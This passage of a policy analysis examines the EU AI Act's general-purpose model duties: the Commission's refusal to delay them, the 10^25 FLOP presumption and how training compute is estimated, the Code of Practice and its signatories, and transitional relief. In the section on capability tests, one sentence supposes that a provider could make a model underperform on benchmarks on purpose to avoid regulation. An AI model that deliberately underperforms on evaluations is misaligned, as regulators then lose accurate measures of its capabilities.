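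She did not promise to delay those duties, though. According to Andrews, she told the same meeting that the debate about a delay had created "much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Addleshaw Goddard quotes her as saying at a press conference in early June that simplification meant cutting bureaucracy and reporting, and that she did not plan to change the legislation's main structure.

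### Who can change a date of application

Article 113 of the Act sets the dates, and the 2024 wording on Mishcon de Reya's page does not allow the Commission to choose others. The Commission also cannot change them by delegated act. If Virkkunen had announced a pause in July, the duties would still have been binding law in August.

Regnier said there was no grace period. That was true of the duties, but model providers already had a year without fines, so lenient enforcement would have given them little extra relief.

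Changing Article 113 requires an amending law, which the Parliament and the Council must both adopt in the same wording. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, as heise online's *AI Regulation* noted in its report on the June ministers' meeting. The Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline.

Regnier mentioned only the co-legislators' role. They had set the deadlines, and the Commission could not overrule them, but they could not reconsider the deadlines until the Commission sent them a proposal. The Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalirek understood this in June, when he called on the Commission to consider amending the Act through the simplification package.

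The high-risk dates later changed in this way. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended text of Article 113, which includes new dates for high-risk systems but leaves the date for the model duties unchanged.

### How fast a delay can become law

Regnier spoke 29 days before the model duties were due to apply. Two "stop-the-clock" laws from 2025, both of which the co-legislators treated as urgent, help show whether the EU could have passed a delay in that time.

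| Step | Delay to sustainability duties | Delay to battery duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 26 February 2025 | 21 May 2025 |
| Parliament's vote | 3 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Council's final approval | 14 April 2025 | 18 July 2025 |
| Entry into force | 17 April 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| Days from proposal to entry into force | 50 | 71 |

The first law, Directive (EU) 2025/794, postponed two sets of duties for companies, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It gave large companies that had not yet started reporting on their social and environmental impact, and smaller listed companies, two more years to begin. It also postponed by one year the first phase of the duties to look for and address harm in companies' operations and supply chains.

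The Council agreed its position four weeks after the proposal. On 1 April the Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence*. This let members skip the committee stage and vote on the law itself two days later, as Ashurst's *EU Parliament adopts Stop-the-clock Omnibus Proposal and process to simplify ESRS starts* (2025) explains. EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/794* (2025) gives 16 April as the date of publication, and the directive entered into force the next day.

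The battery law is an even closer parallel, because the deadline it moved fell in August 2025. From 18 August 2025, a 2023 regulation would have required companies that sell batteries in the EU to check where their raw materials came from. The Commission proposed a two-year delay, the length the company heads wanted for the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation as regards obligations of economic operators concerning battery due diligence* (2025). EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1561* (2025) enacted the delay under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114, which covers the single market, is also one of the legal bases of the AI Act.

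The reasons were similar too. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2025), the Commission wanted battery companies to have time to prepare with the help of guidelines, and to resolve problems with outside verification. Members approved the delay by 542 votes to 97, with 12 abstentions, six days after Regnier's briefing. Linklaters' *EU Regulation delaying due diligence rules for batteries published in the OJEU* (2025) reported that the delay entered into force on 31 July, which was 18 days before the duties were due.

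If the Commission had proposed a delay to the AI Act on 4 July and the co-legislators had moved as fast as they did on the sustainability directive, the new law would have entered into force on 23 August. At the pace of the battery law, it would have entered into force on 13 September. The Parliament's summer break would probably have pushed it later. By the time Regnier spoke, it was almost certainly too late to change the date for the model duties before they took effect.

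The Commission had only recently run out of time to delay the model duties. To have a delay in force by 2 August, it would have needed to propose one by 13 June at the faster pace, or by 23 May at the slower one. The Code was already late on both dates. When Virkkunen told ministers in early June that a postponement was possible, she had about a week left to propose one for the model duties, even at the faster pace. The founders and the company heads wrote too late for a change before August.

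These comparisons may give too optimistic a picture of an AI delay. Both laws dealt mainly with dates, and in March 2025 the EU's heads of government had called for the first to be adopted by June. CCIA Europe wanted them to intervene on the AI Act as well, but the only request the Council of the EU lists from their June summit is for faster work on defence.

Support among the member states was also mixed. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the June meeting that his country was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online, but Spain opposed a halt. Kai Zenner, who works for the MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that it was hard to predict what the Parliament would support. When the Commission eventually proposed new dates for the high-risk rules along with other amendments, the Parliament and the Council took more than seven months to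 adopt them.

### What the Commission could have done

A delay was still possible after 2 August. The Commission could have proposed a law in July to suspend the model duties from September or October until a new date. Providers of new models would have had to comply for a few weeks or months before the suspension, with no risk of a fine from the Commission.

The sustainability directive came close to this. It became law in April 2025 and spared some companies from reporting on financial years that had begun on 1 January. But their reports were not due until 2026, so the directive did not suspend a duty they were already supposed to be performing.

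Suspending the model duties late might have been bad policy, but for reasons that would not have made it unlawful. Providers that had prepared on time would have gained least from it. Software companies would have been entitled to information about the models they built on, lost that right, and regained it two years later.

The law therefore explains only part of the refusal. The Commission could not lawfully move the date alone, and by 4 July it could not realistically have obtained a new law before 2 August. It could have proposed a delay that took effect after that date, but chose not to. The legal reason was weaker still for the high-risk rules, because their deadline was almost thirteen months away, several times as long as either of the two stop-the-clock laws had taken to pass.

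The Commission's behaviour over the following months also shows that it had a choice, because it had still not decided on the high-risk requirements after the legal deadlines had supposedly settled the matter in July. On 6 August Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, expected a decision no earlier than September. By 29 August it was due "very, very soon", according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'*.

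The Commission's refusals also became narrower. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that on 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a Parliament committee that there would be no "overall moratorium". That wording left room for a partial one. A day later, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Virkkunen wanted to keep the original timeline, but that the Commission was considering a stop-the-clock proposal for November or December.

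Regnier gave no political reasons for leaving the model duties alone, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Zenner described the Commission as "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other. Roccia pointed to the looming trade war with the United States, in which the EU was defending its digital rules as non-negotiable. She also noted that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen faced a no-confidence vote in the Parliament the following week, a bad time to ask its members for a contentious favour. According to IAPP, Irish MEP Michael McNamara thought a delay was acceptable but feared that the Act would lose momentum if the delay was long.

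All of these pressures also applied to the high-risk rules, so they do not explain why the Commission later proposed to delay those rules and not the model duties. The state of the guidance probably explains the difference better. In July the Code was days from publication, and once it was out, model providers lost their main argument for waiting. The high-risk standards were still missing in November. *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Virkkunen said that month that the standards needed to be ready a year before the rules applied. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, which was then less than nine months away.

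## How the July 2025 guidelines apply the 10^25 FLOP presumption

On 18 July 2025, two weeks after Regnier ruled out a pause, the Commission published its guidelines on the model duties. The guidelines gave companies some of the clarity they had asked for, including instructions for working out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. They did not change that figure, which is set in Article 51(2) of the Act, because guidelines can interpret a law but not amend it.

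The Parliament and the Council can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by adopting an amending law, or the Commission can change it by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3). A delegated act is easier because the Parliament and the Council can block it but do not have to vote for it. Regnier defended the deadlines by saying that the Commission could do little about them, but that defence would not have applied to the threshold.

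### Attempts to raise the figure

The Commission had even more freedom with the guidelines' lower figure, an indicative test for what counts as a general-purpose AI model, because the Act defines that term without a number. It proposed 10^22 FLOP in the April 2025 consultation draft and raised this to 10^23 in the final text less than three months later, without needing a vote. It explains in a footnote that some of the draft's examples were models that universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research, which it no longer considered representative. The final annex lists eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

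France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold for systemic risk too, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update, and preferred to keep it separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

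The Commission left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged in the Digital Omnibus it presented in November 2025. CCIA Europe complained that it had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews reported. In spring 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The figure was unchanged in late July 2026.

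### Estimating and notifying before training

Under the guidelines, a provider must estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, because later fine-tuning could raise it above the threshold.

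The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider reached it. The Commission will often receive it before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), one of six studies by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, points out that such an early notice gives little information about a model's risks. It suggests a first notice three to four weeks before training, a second with more detail once training ends, and a third for the finished model. The Commission adopted the idea of an early notice but did not require the two later ones, although providers that sign the Code of Practice also report their risk measures to the AI Office.

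At present, a company must notify the Commission only when a model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP or when the company makes a large modification to a model already in the systemic-risk class. But Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. Under a literal reading, a company that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would owe the systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

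### Contesting the presumption

A provider that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model should not be classed as a systemic-risk model. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed theirs. The Commission wants benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, parameter count, training data and the tools the model will use. A provider that has not yet trained the model can submit forecasts instead, such as extrapolations from smaller models.

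The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 should have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25. It will also compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, rather than with a fixed level of capability. As the leading models improve, a newcomer with the same training compute should therefore find it slightly easier to contest the presumption, even if the Act's threshold stays the same.

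Safeguards don't count toward rebutting the presumption, whether the provider has installed them or only plans to. In the Commission's view, a model with dangerous abilities and good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The opposite rule would be hard to defend because a provider could cite its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

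It is less clear what happens if a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk for some other reason. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as requiring both the capabilities and a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). The Commission classifies a model as soon as it has the capabilities, then lets the provider argue that it is an exception. The two readings would give the same answer for most models, but they could differ on who has to prove whether a systemic risk exists, since the Commission's reading requires the provider to show that it doesn't.

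The duties apply from the time a model meets the condition, even while the provider contests the presumption. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. Before a rejection, the provider can see its file and respond to a draft decision. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a small company might spend months on risk assessments that turn out to be unnecessary. Even after a successful challenge, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

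*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because 10^25 FLOP definitively sets which models count, while the Act's other language is vague. The burdens of contesting the presumption support this prediction. A provider that contests it must give the Commission detailed technical information while still carrying out the duties, so some providers will probably decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

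### Designation below the threshold

When the Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, the duties start on the day it informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The guidelines describe no similar review for a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission, and later fell behind.

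The Commission can also designate a model when the provider should have notified it and did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. The power to designate has applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to fine applies from 2 August 2026.

ESM3 is a biological model that can design new proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) is clearly right to argue that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b).

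It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model at all. The indicative test in the guidelines requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and the Commission's examples exclude models that only play chess or predict the weather. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that fail this test but can still perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It is debatable whether designing many kinds of protein counts as a wide range. The Commission can therefore designate a small, efficient language model more easily than a specialised scientific one, even though the scientific model might add more to the danger of biological weapons.

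### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Hugo Weber of Mirakl had complained about a similar gap in the rules for AI systems. For models, the European Commission normally treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

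If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect the risks. The basic duties in Article 53 are narrower for these companies, which need to document only the modification and the data they used for it. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as mainly preparing for the future.

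It chose a relative limit because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed limit would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones.

If a company can't determine or estimate the original model's training compute, its threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The threshold can therefore depend on what the company knows. If the original took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on its modification before it becomes a provider, while a company that can't determine or estimate it becomes one at about a quarter of that amount.

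There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model contains 1.1 × 10^25. The second company would not normally become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first developer had no part in the addition, so probably neither would have to notify the Commission. But the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the change was significant enough.

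### Two ways to estimate training compute

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods of estimating training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors, L is their running time in seconds, H is each processor's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak it achieves. The developer of one language model in the annex reported 370,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. The European Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

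The second method starts from the model. For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the formula is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

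Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a similar estimate of about 4 × 10^25. The table compares the model with three smaller ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
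|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | No |

The second and third models have the same number of parameters, but only one exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The larger amount of data is realistic, because developers trained two very small models in the annex on 36 trillion tokens. A developer that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would have to notify the Commission.

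Both formulas cover a single training run, but the Act requires a cumulative total. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For instance, a provider that generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers can leave out compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned from them, and for training separate "reward models" that score the main model's answers.

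Providers may use either method, or another of their own, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would stay under the threshold even if its estimate were 30% too low.

Erben and colleagues wanted the authorities to require both methods for every model, since a large mismatch between the results can reveal a mistake or a false report, but the guidelines let providers choose the method. They also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their providers declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the reliance on self-reported figures as a weakness that the EU's rules share with the American reporting rules of 2023.

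### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It does not list variants of the same underlying model separately, which roughly matches how the Commission treats a provider's own later versions. Where developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from a model's benchmark results, so the count is approximate. The count is also undated, and the true number is probably higher now. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

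Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the lower figure is about three times Epoch's count.

Far fewer companies than models exceed the threshold, because one developer can have several models above it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about five to fifteen providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that this assumption might not last, because the threshold had applied to a handful of models when the EU adopted the Act but might soon cover many that were no longer among the most advanced.

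The cause is growth in the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models increased four- to fivefold every year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a training run that matched the world's largest would be a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth the size of the largest two years later, but it would still be above 10^25 FLOP if it had started there.

### What a compute count misses

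A model that is no longer advanced could still have a high count of training operations, and the count can also miss abilities that come from other sources, such as "test-time" compute, which a model uses while it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, works through a problem at length before it replies. Giving such a model more time can improve its answers without adding to its training total. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have adopted methods like this.

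The Commission counts fine-tuning and private synthetic data toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but not test-time compute. Signatories to the Code must consider test-time compute when they assess a model's risks, but only if the model is already classed as systemic-risk. A model below the threshold would not trigger the presumption even if running it for longer made it much more capable.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large "parent" model to teach a smaller one, creates a similar difficulty. The smaller model can end up with much of the parent's ability, but the guidelines leave the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total. This is partly sensible, because otherwise almost every model distilled from a leading one would exceed the threshold, including some that are far less capable. But it also means the compute count can greatly understate what a distilled model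 can do.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues accept both arguments and say the choice depends on which models regulators want to cover. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if regulators want to cover the leading models at any given time, and fall as algorithms improve if they want to cover every model above a particular level of ability.

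The Act gives some support to each aim. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold. Yet a model that poses the dangers in Recital 110, such as helping a small group make biological weapons, would presumably still pose them after better models come out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt in the meantime, for example by using newer AI systems for defence. That seems more plausible for software vulnerabilities, which companies can patch, than for biological weapons.

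### Whether to raise, replace or keep 10^25

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute thresholds work best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate its limited staff on these. They also want the threshold reviewed twice a year, and suggest that regulators could tie it to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of the largest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

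Their proposal keeps compute as a test. One of them, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, which supported compute as a first filter partly because outsiders can verify it. The 2025 study adds that the filter doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models it misses.

Other critics object to relying on compute at all. The think tank CERRE (2025) sees the thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original, technologically neutral approach, which focused on how people use a system. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* calls both 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary and without scientific grounding. If that is right, raising the threshold to 10^26 would not help, and regulators would need to measure capabilities more directly.

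*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, would classify a model as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score on four benchmarks reached that of a reference model. The benchmarks test general knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult mathematics and programming. To decide how much weight each should have, Hobbhahn and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the common patterns behind a set of related scores, to the results of more than 30 models. To save effort, a model that did badly on individual benchmarks would not have to be tested on the rest.

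The method relies on an earlier finding that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results. If that finding holds, the exact choice of benchmarks matters less than one might expect, as long as they are diverse. Unlike a compute count, the combined score would also reflect the quality of the training data and could identify a small model that performs like a large one.

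A capability test has its own weaknesses. A provider could make its model underperform on purpose to avoid the duties, or the test questions could leak into the training data and inflate the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose countermeasures, including private benchmarks, and want the method updated every six months. The test can also become outdated quickly. Their example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the reference, and today that test would probably classify a great many models as having high-impact capabilities. Because general ability is not the same as danger, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, from the same collection, proposes combining a capability trigger with tests for specific risks, although it acknowledges that such tests are still in development.

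Benchmarks could not replace compute as the trigger for a notice that comes before training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. They would be more useful after training, when the Commission has to decide whether to accept a provider's objection or designate a model below the threshold. Article 51(3) of the Act already directs the Commission to supplement the thresholds with benchmarks and indicators.

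The best reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 is that it requires providers to notify the Commission themselves. If the threshold were 10^26, a company that trained an exceptionally efficient model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not trigger the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice the model, gather the evidence and designate it. Under the 10^25 threshold, the company must notify the Commission, and must supply the evidence itself if it wants an exemption. A provider can correct the error if the presumption wrongly covers its model, but the public may only find out about a missed model after some harm has occurred.

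This argument depends on objections taking little time or money to resolve, which the July 2025 guidelines do not guarantee. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the experts behind the Code's safety chapter saw this problem and urged a higher threshold and regular reviews of the Code. They also suggested a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption, capability-based tests, and enforcement priorities that focus on the most advanced models. A faster procedure would help the provider of an ageing or mediocre model without exempting an efficient one, and the Commission could introduce it without changing the threshold in the Act. But the Commission would need enough staff to answer every objection promptly. If dozens of providers objected at once and waited months for a reply, raising the threshold would be the better choice.

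## The relief companies received without a change of date

The duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, but the Act had included three forms of relief since 2024. Companies could follow a voluntary code instead of devising their own methods of compliance, the Commission could not fine them for the first year, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice came out in 2025, and the Commission also made promises that year about how it would treat providers in the first year.

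### What the Code of Practice asks for

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They went through three drafts and finished about two months after the May deadline, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. If they had also missed 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules on every provider through an implementing act, a measure for applying a law uniformly across the EU. The companies that complained about the missing Code might then have faced binding rules in its place.

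The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for a model's technical documentation, and the copyright chapter describes how to set up the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is only for the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

Its first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, a document that outlines how the company manages systemic risks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The headings show that a provider has to decide how it will monitor a model after release, when it will bring in independent assessors, what its report on each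 model will contain, when it will update that report, and who in the company is responsible for risk.

Signatories must also put safety measures in place. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples, which include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. A provider can also release a model in stages, for instance by giving access only to vetted users at first or by holding back the parameters. Some of the other examples, such as techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, were beyond what most developers could do in 2025.

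The chapter also requires independent external evaluation, including after a model is on the market. This requirement applies only if the provider can find qualified assessors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that there may be too few, so a provider could treat it as optional in practice. The European Commission made a similar allowance in its July 2025 guidelines, saying it would take into account that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might apply them inconsistently.

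### What a signature is worth

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission says that for companies that commit to the Code, it will focus on checking whether they keep to it. That is a more manageable question than the very open one of whether a company has done enough about systemic risk. The Commission may also reduce a fine if the company has carried out its commitments under the Code.

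A company that doesn't sign the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

*Frontier AI Auditing* overstates the benefit of signing the Code by calling it a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards give a provider that presumption, according to the guidelines, and the Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that it has broken the law.

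### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies signed in time for the first list on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven were AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number.

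Many of these companies probably have no model with systemic risk, so for the systemic-risk duties, which companies signed matters more than how many. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts behind the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the chapter was meant for, and all three developers signed. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also signed, although both had supported the call for a two-year pause.

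xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. This is a surprising choice if the systemic-risk duties were the most burdensome part of the rules, because xAI accepted the chapter on those and declined the two that deal with documentation and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Kroet (2025) reported. He said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He added that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about over-reach, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

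Kaplan's second reason has some force because of the gap analysis. If the AI Office compares Meta's measures with the Code, a measure in the Code that goes beyond the Act could become the standard by which it judges Meta, even though signing is voluntary and the Code states that it adds no obligations to those in the Act. Whether that has happened depends on how the AI Office uses the comparison. A company that thought it was being held to more than the Act requires could go to court.

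Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from any duty. The same is true of the Chinese developers, none of which had signed when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still not on the list of signatories that September.

### The year without fines

In section 5.3 of the guidelines, the European Commission explained what it would do during the year before it could investigate or fine providers:

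- The AI Office would help providers comply, and it invited them to make contact immediately.
- A company that was training or planning a model, and expected difficulty with the duties, should tell the AI Office how and when it would meet them.
- A company that had never released a model with systemic risk would receive "particular consideration", so that it could bring its first one to market on time.

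The Commission also accepted that providers might not be able to carry out every measure immediately, whether they followed the Code or an alternative. These promises did not depend on signing the Code. Signatories had a smaller advantage. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office said it would work closely with providers, and "in particular" with those that adhered to the Code.

Any provider that had trained, was training or was planning a model with systemic risk for release after 2 August 2025 still had to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date, by 16 August. The Commission wrote that the lack of enforcement "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations".

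Some early accounts blurred this distinction. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply, which was wrong for new models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) called the year to August 2026 a "grace period" but correctly said new models had to comply from August 2025.

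The Commission said that from August 2026 it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This suggests that a company that ignored its duties for eleven months and then complied fully would escape a fine, although the Commission did not promise that. If companies read it that way, they had little financial reason to comply before the summer of 2026.

### Models already on the market

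The table uses three models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to compare the August 2027 deadline for older models, under Article 111(3), with the dates for newer ones. Its dates apply if each model comes from its own pre-training run and its provider doesn't contest the classification.

| Release in the EU | When the duties bind | When a fine becomes possible | Time from release to first possible fine |
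|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | After 2 August 2027 | About 29 months |
| September 2025 | Notification by 16 August 2025; all the duties by release at the latest | From 2 August 2026 | About 11 months |
| September 2026 | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP; all the duties by release at the latest | As soon as the provider breaches a duty, but not before 2 August 2026 | None |

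The March 2025 model gets by far the best treatment. Its provider could sell it for more than two years without meeting any of the model duties, and would never have to meet them if it withdrew the model before August 2027. A competitor that released a better model six months later would have to comply almost two years earlier.

The Commission widened this relief in 2025 by treating every later version from the same pre-training run as the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. If GPT-5 came from the same run as a model already on the market, OpenAI had until 2027 to comply. If not, the duties applied at once. OpenAI has settled this question for some later models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for example, states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model, so the 2027 deadline cannot apply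 to it.

The European Commission also said in its guidelines that providers of older models need not retrain them, or make them "unlearn" data, where this is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. This concession is sensible, since a developer cannot now ask for permission it should have sought in 2022, but rightsholders get less from providers of older models than from providers of new ones.

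None of these 2025 concessions postponed any duty for a model from a new pre-training run. The year without fines and the 2027 deadline gave companies more relief, but both were already law when the company heads wrote their letter.

### The training summaries as a test

The first year may in effect have been a pause, because companies had no reason to obey rules that nobody could enforce, or the duties may still have changed what companies did. The best evidence comes from a basic duty, the public summary of training content, because it is one of the few things in the Act that outsiders can check.

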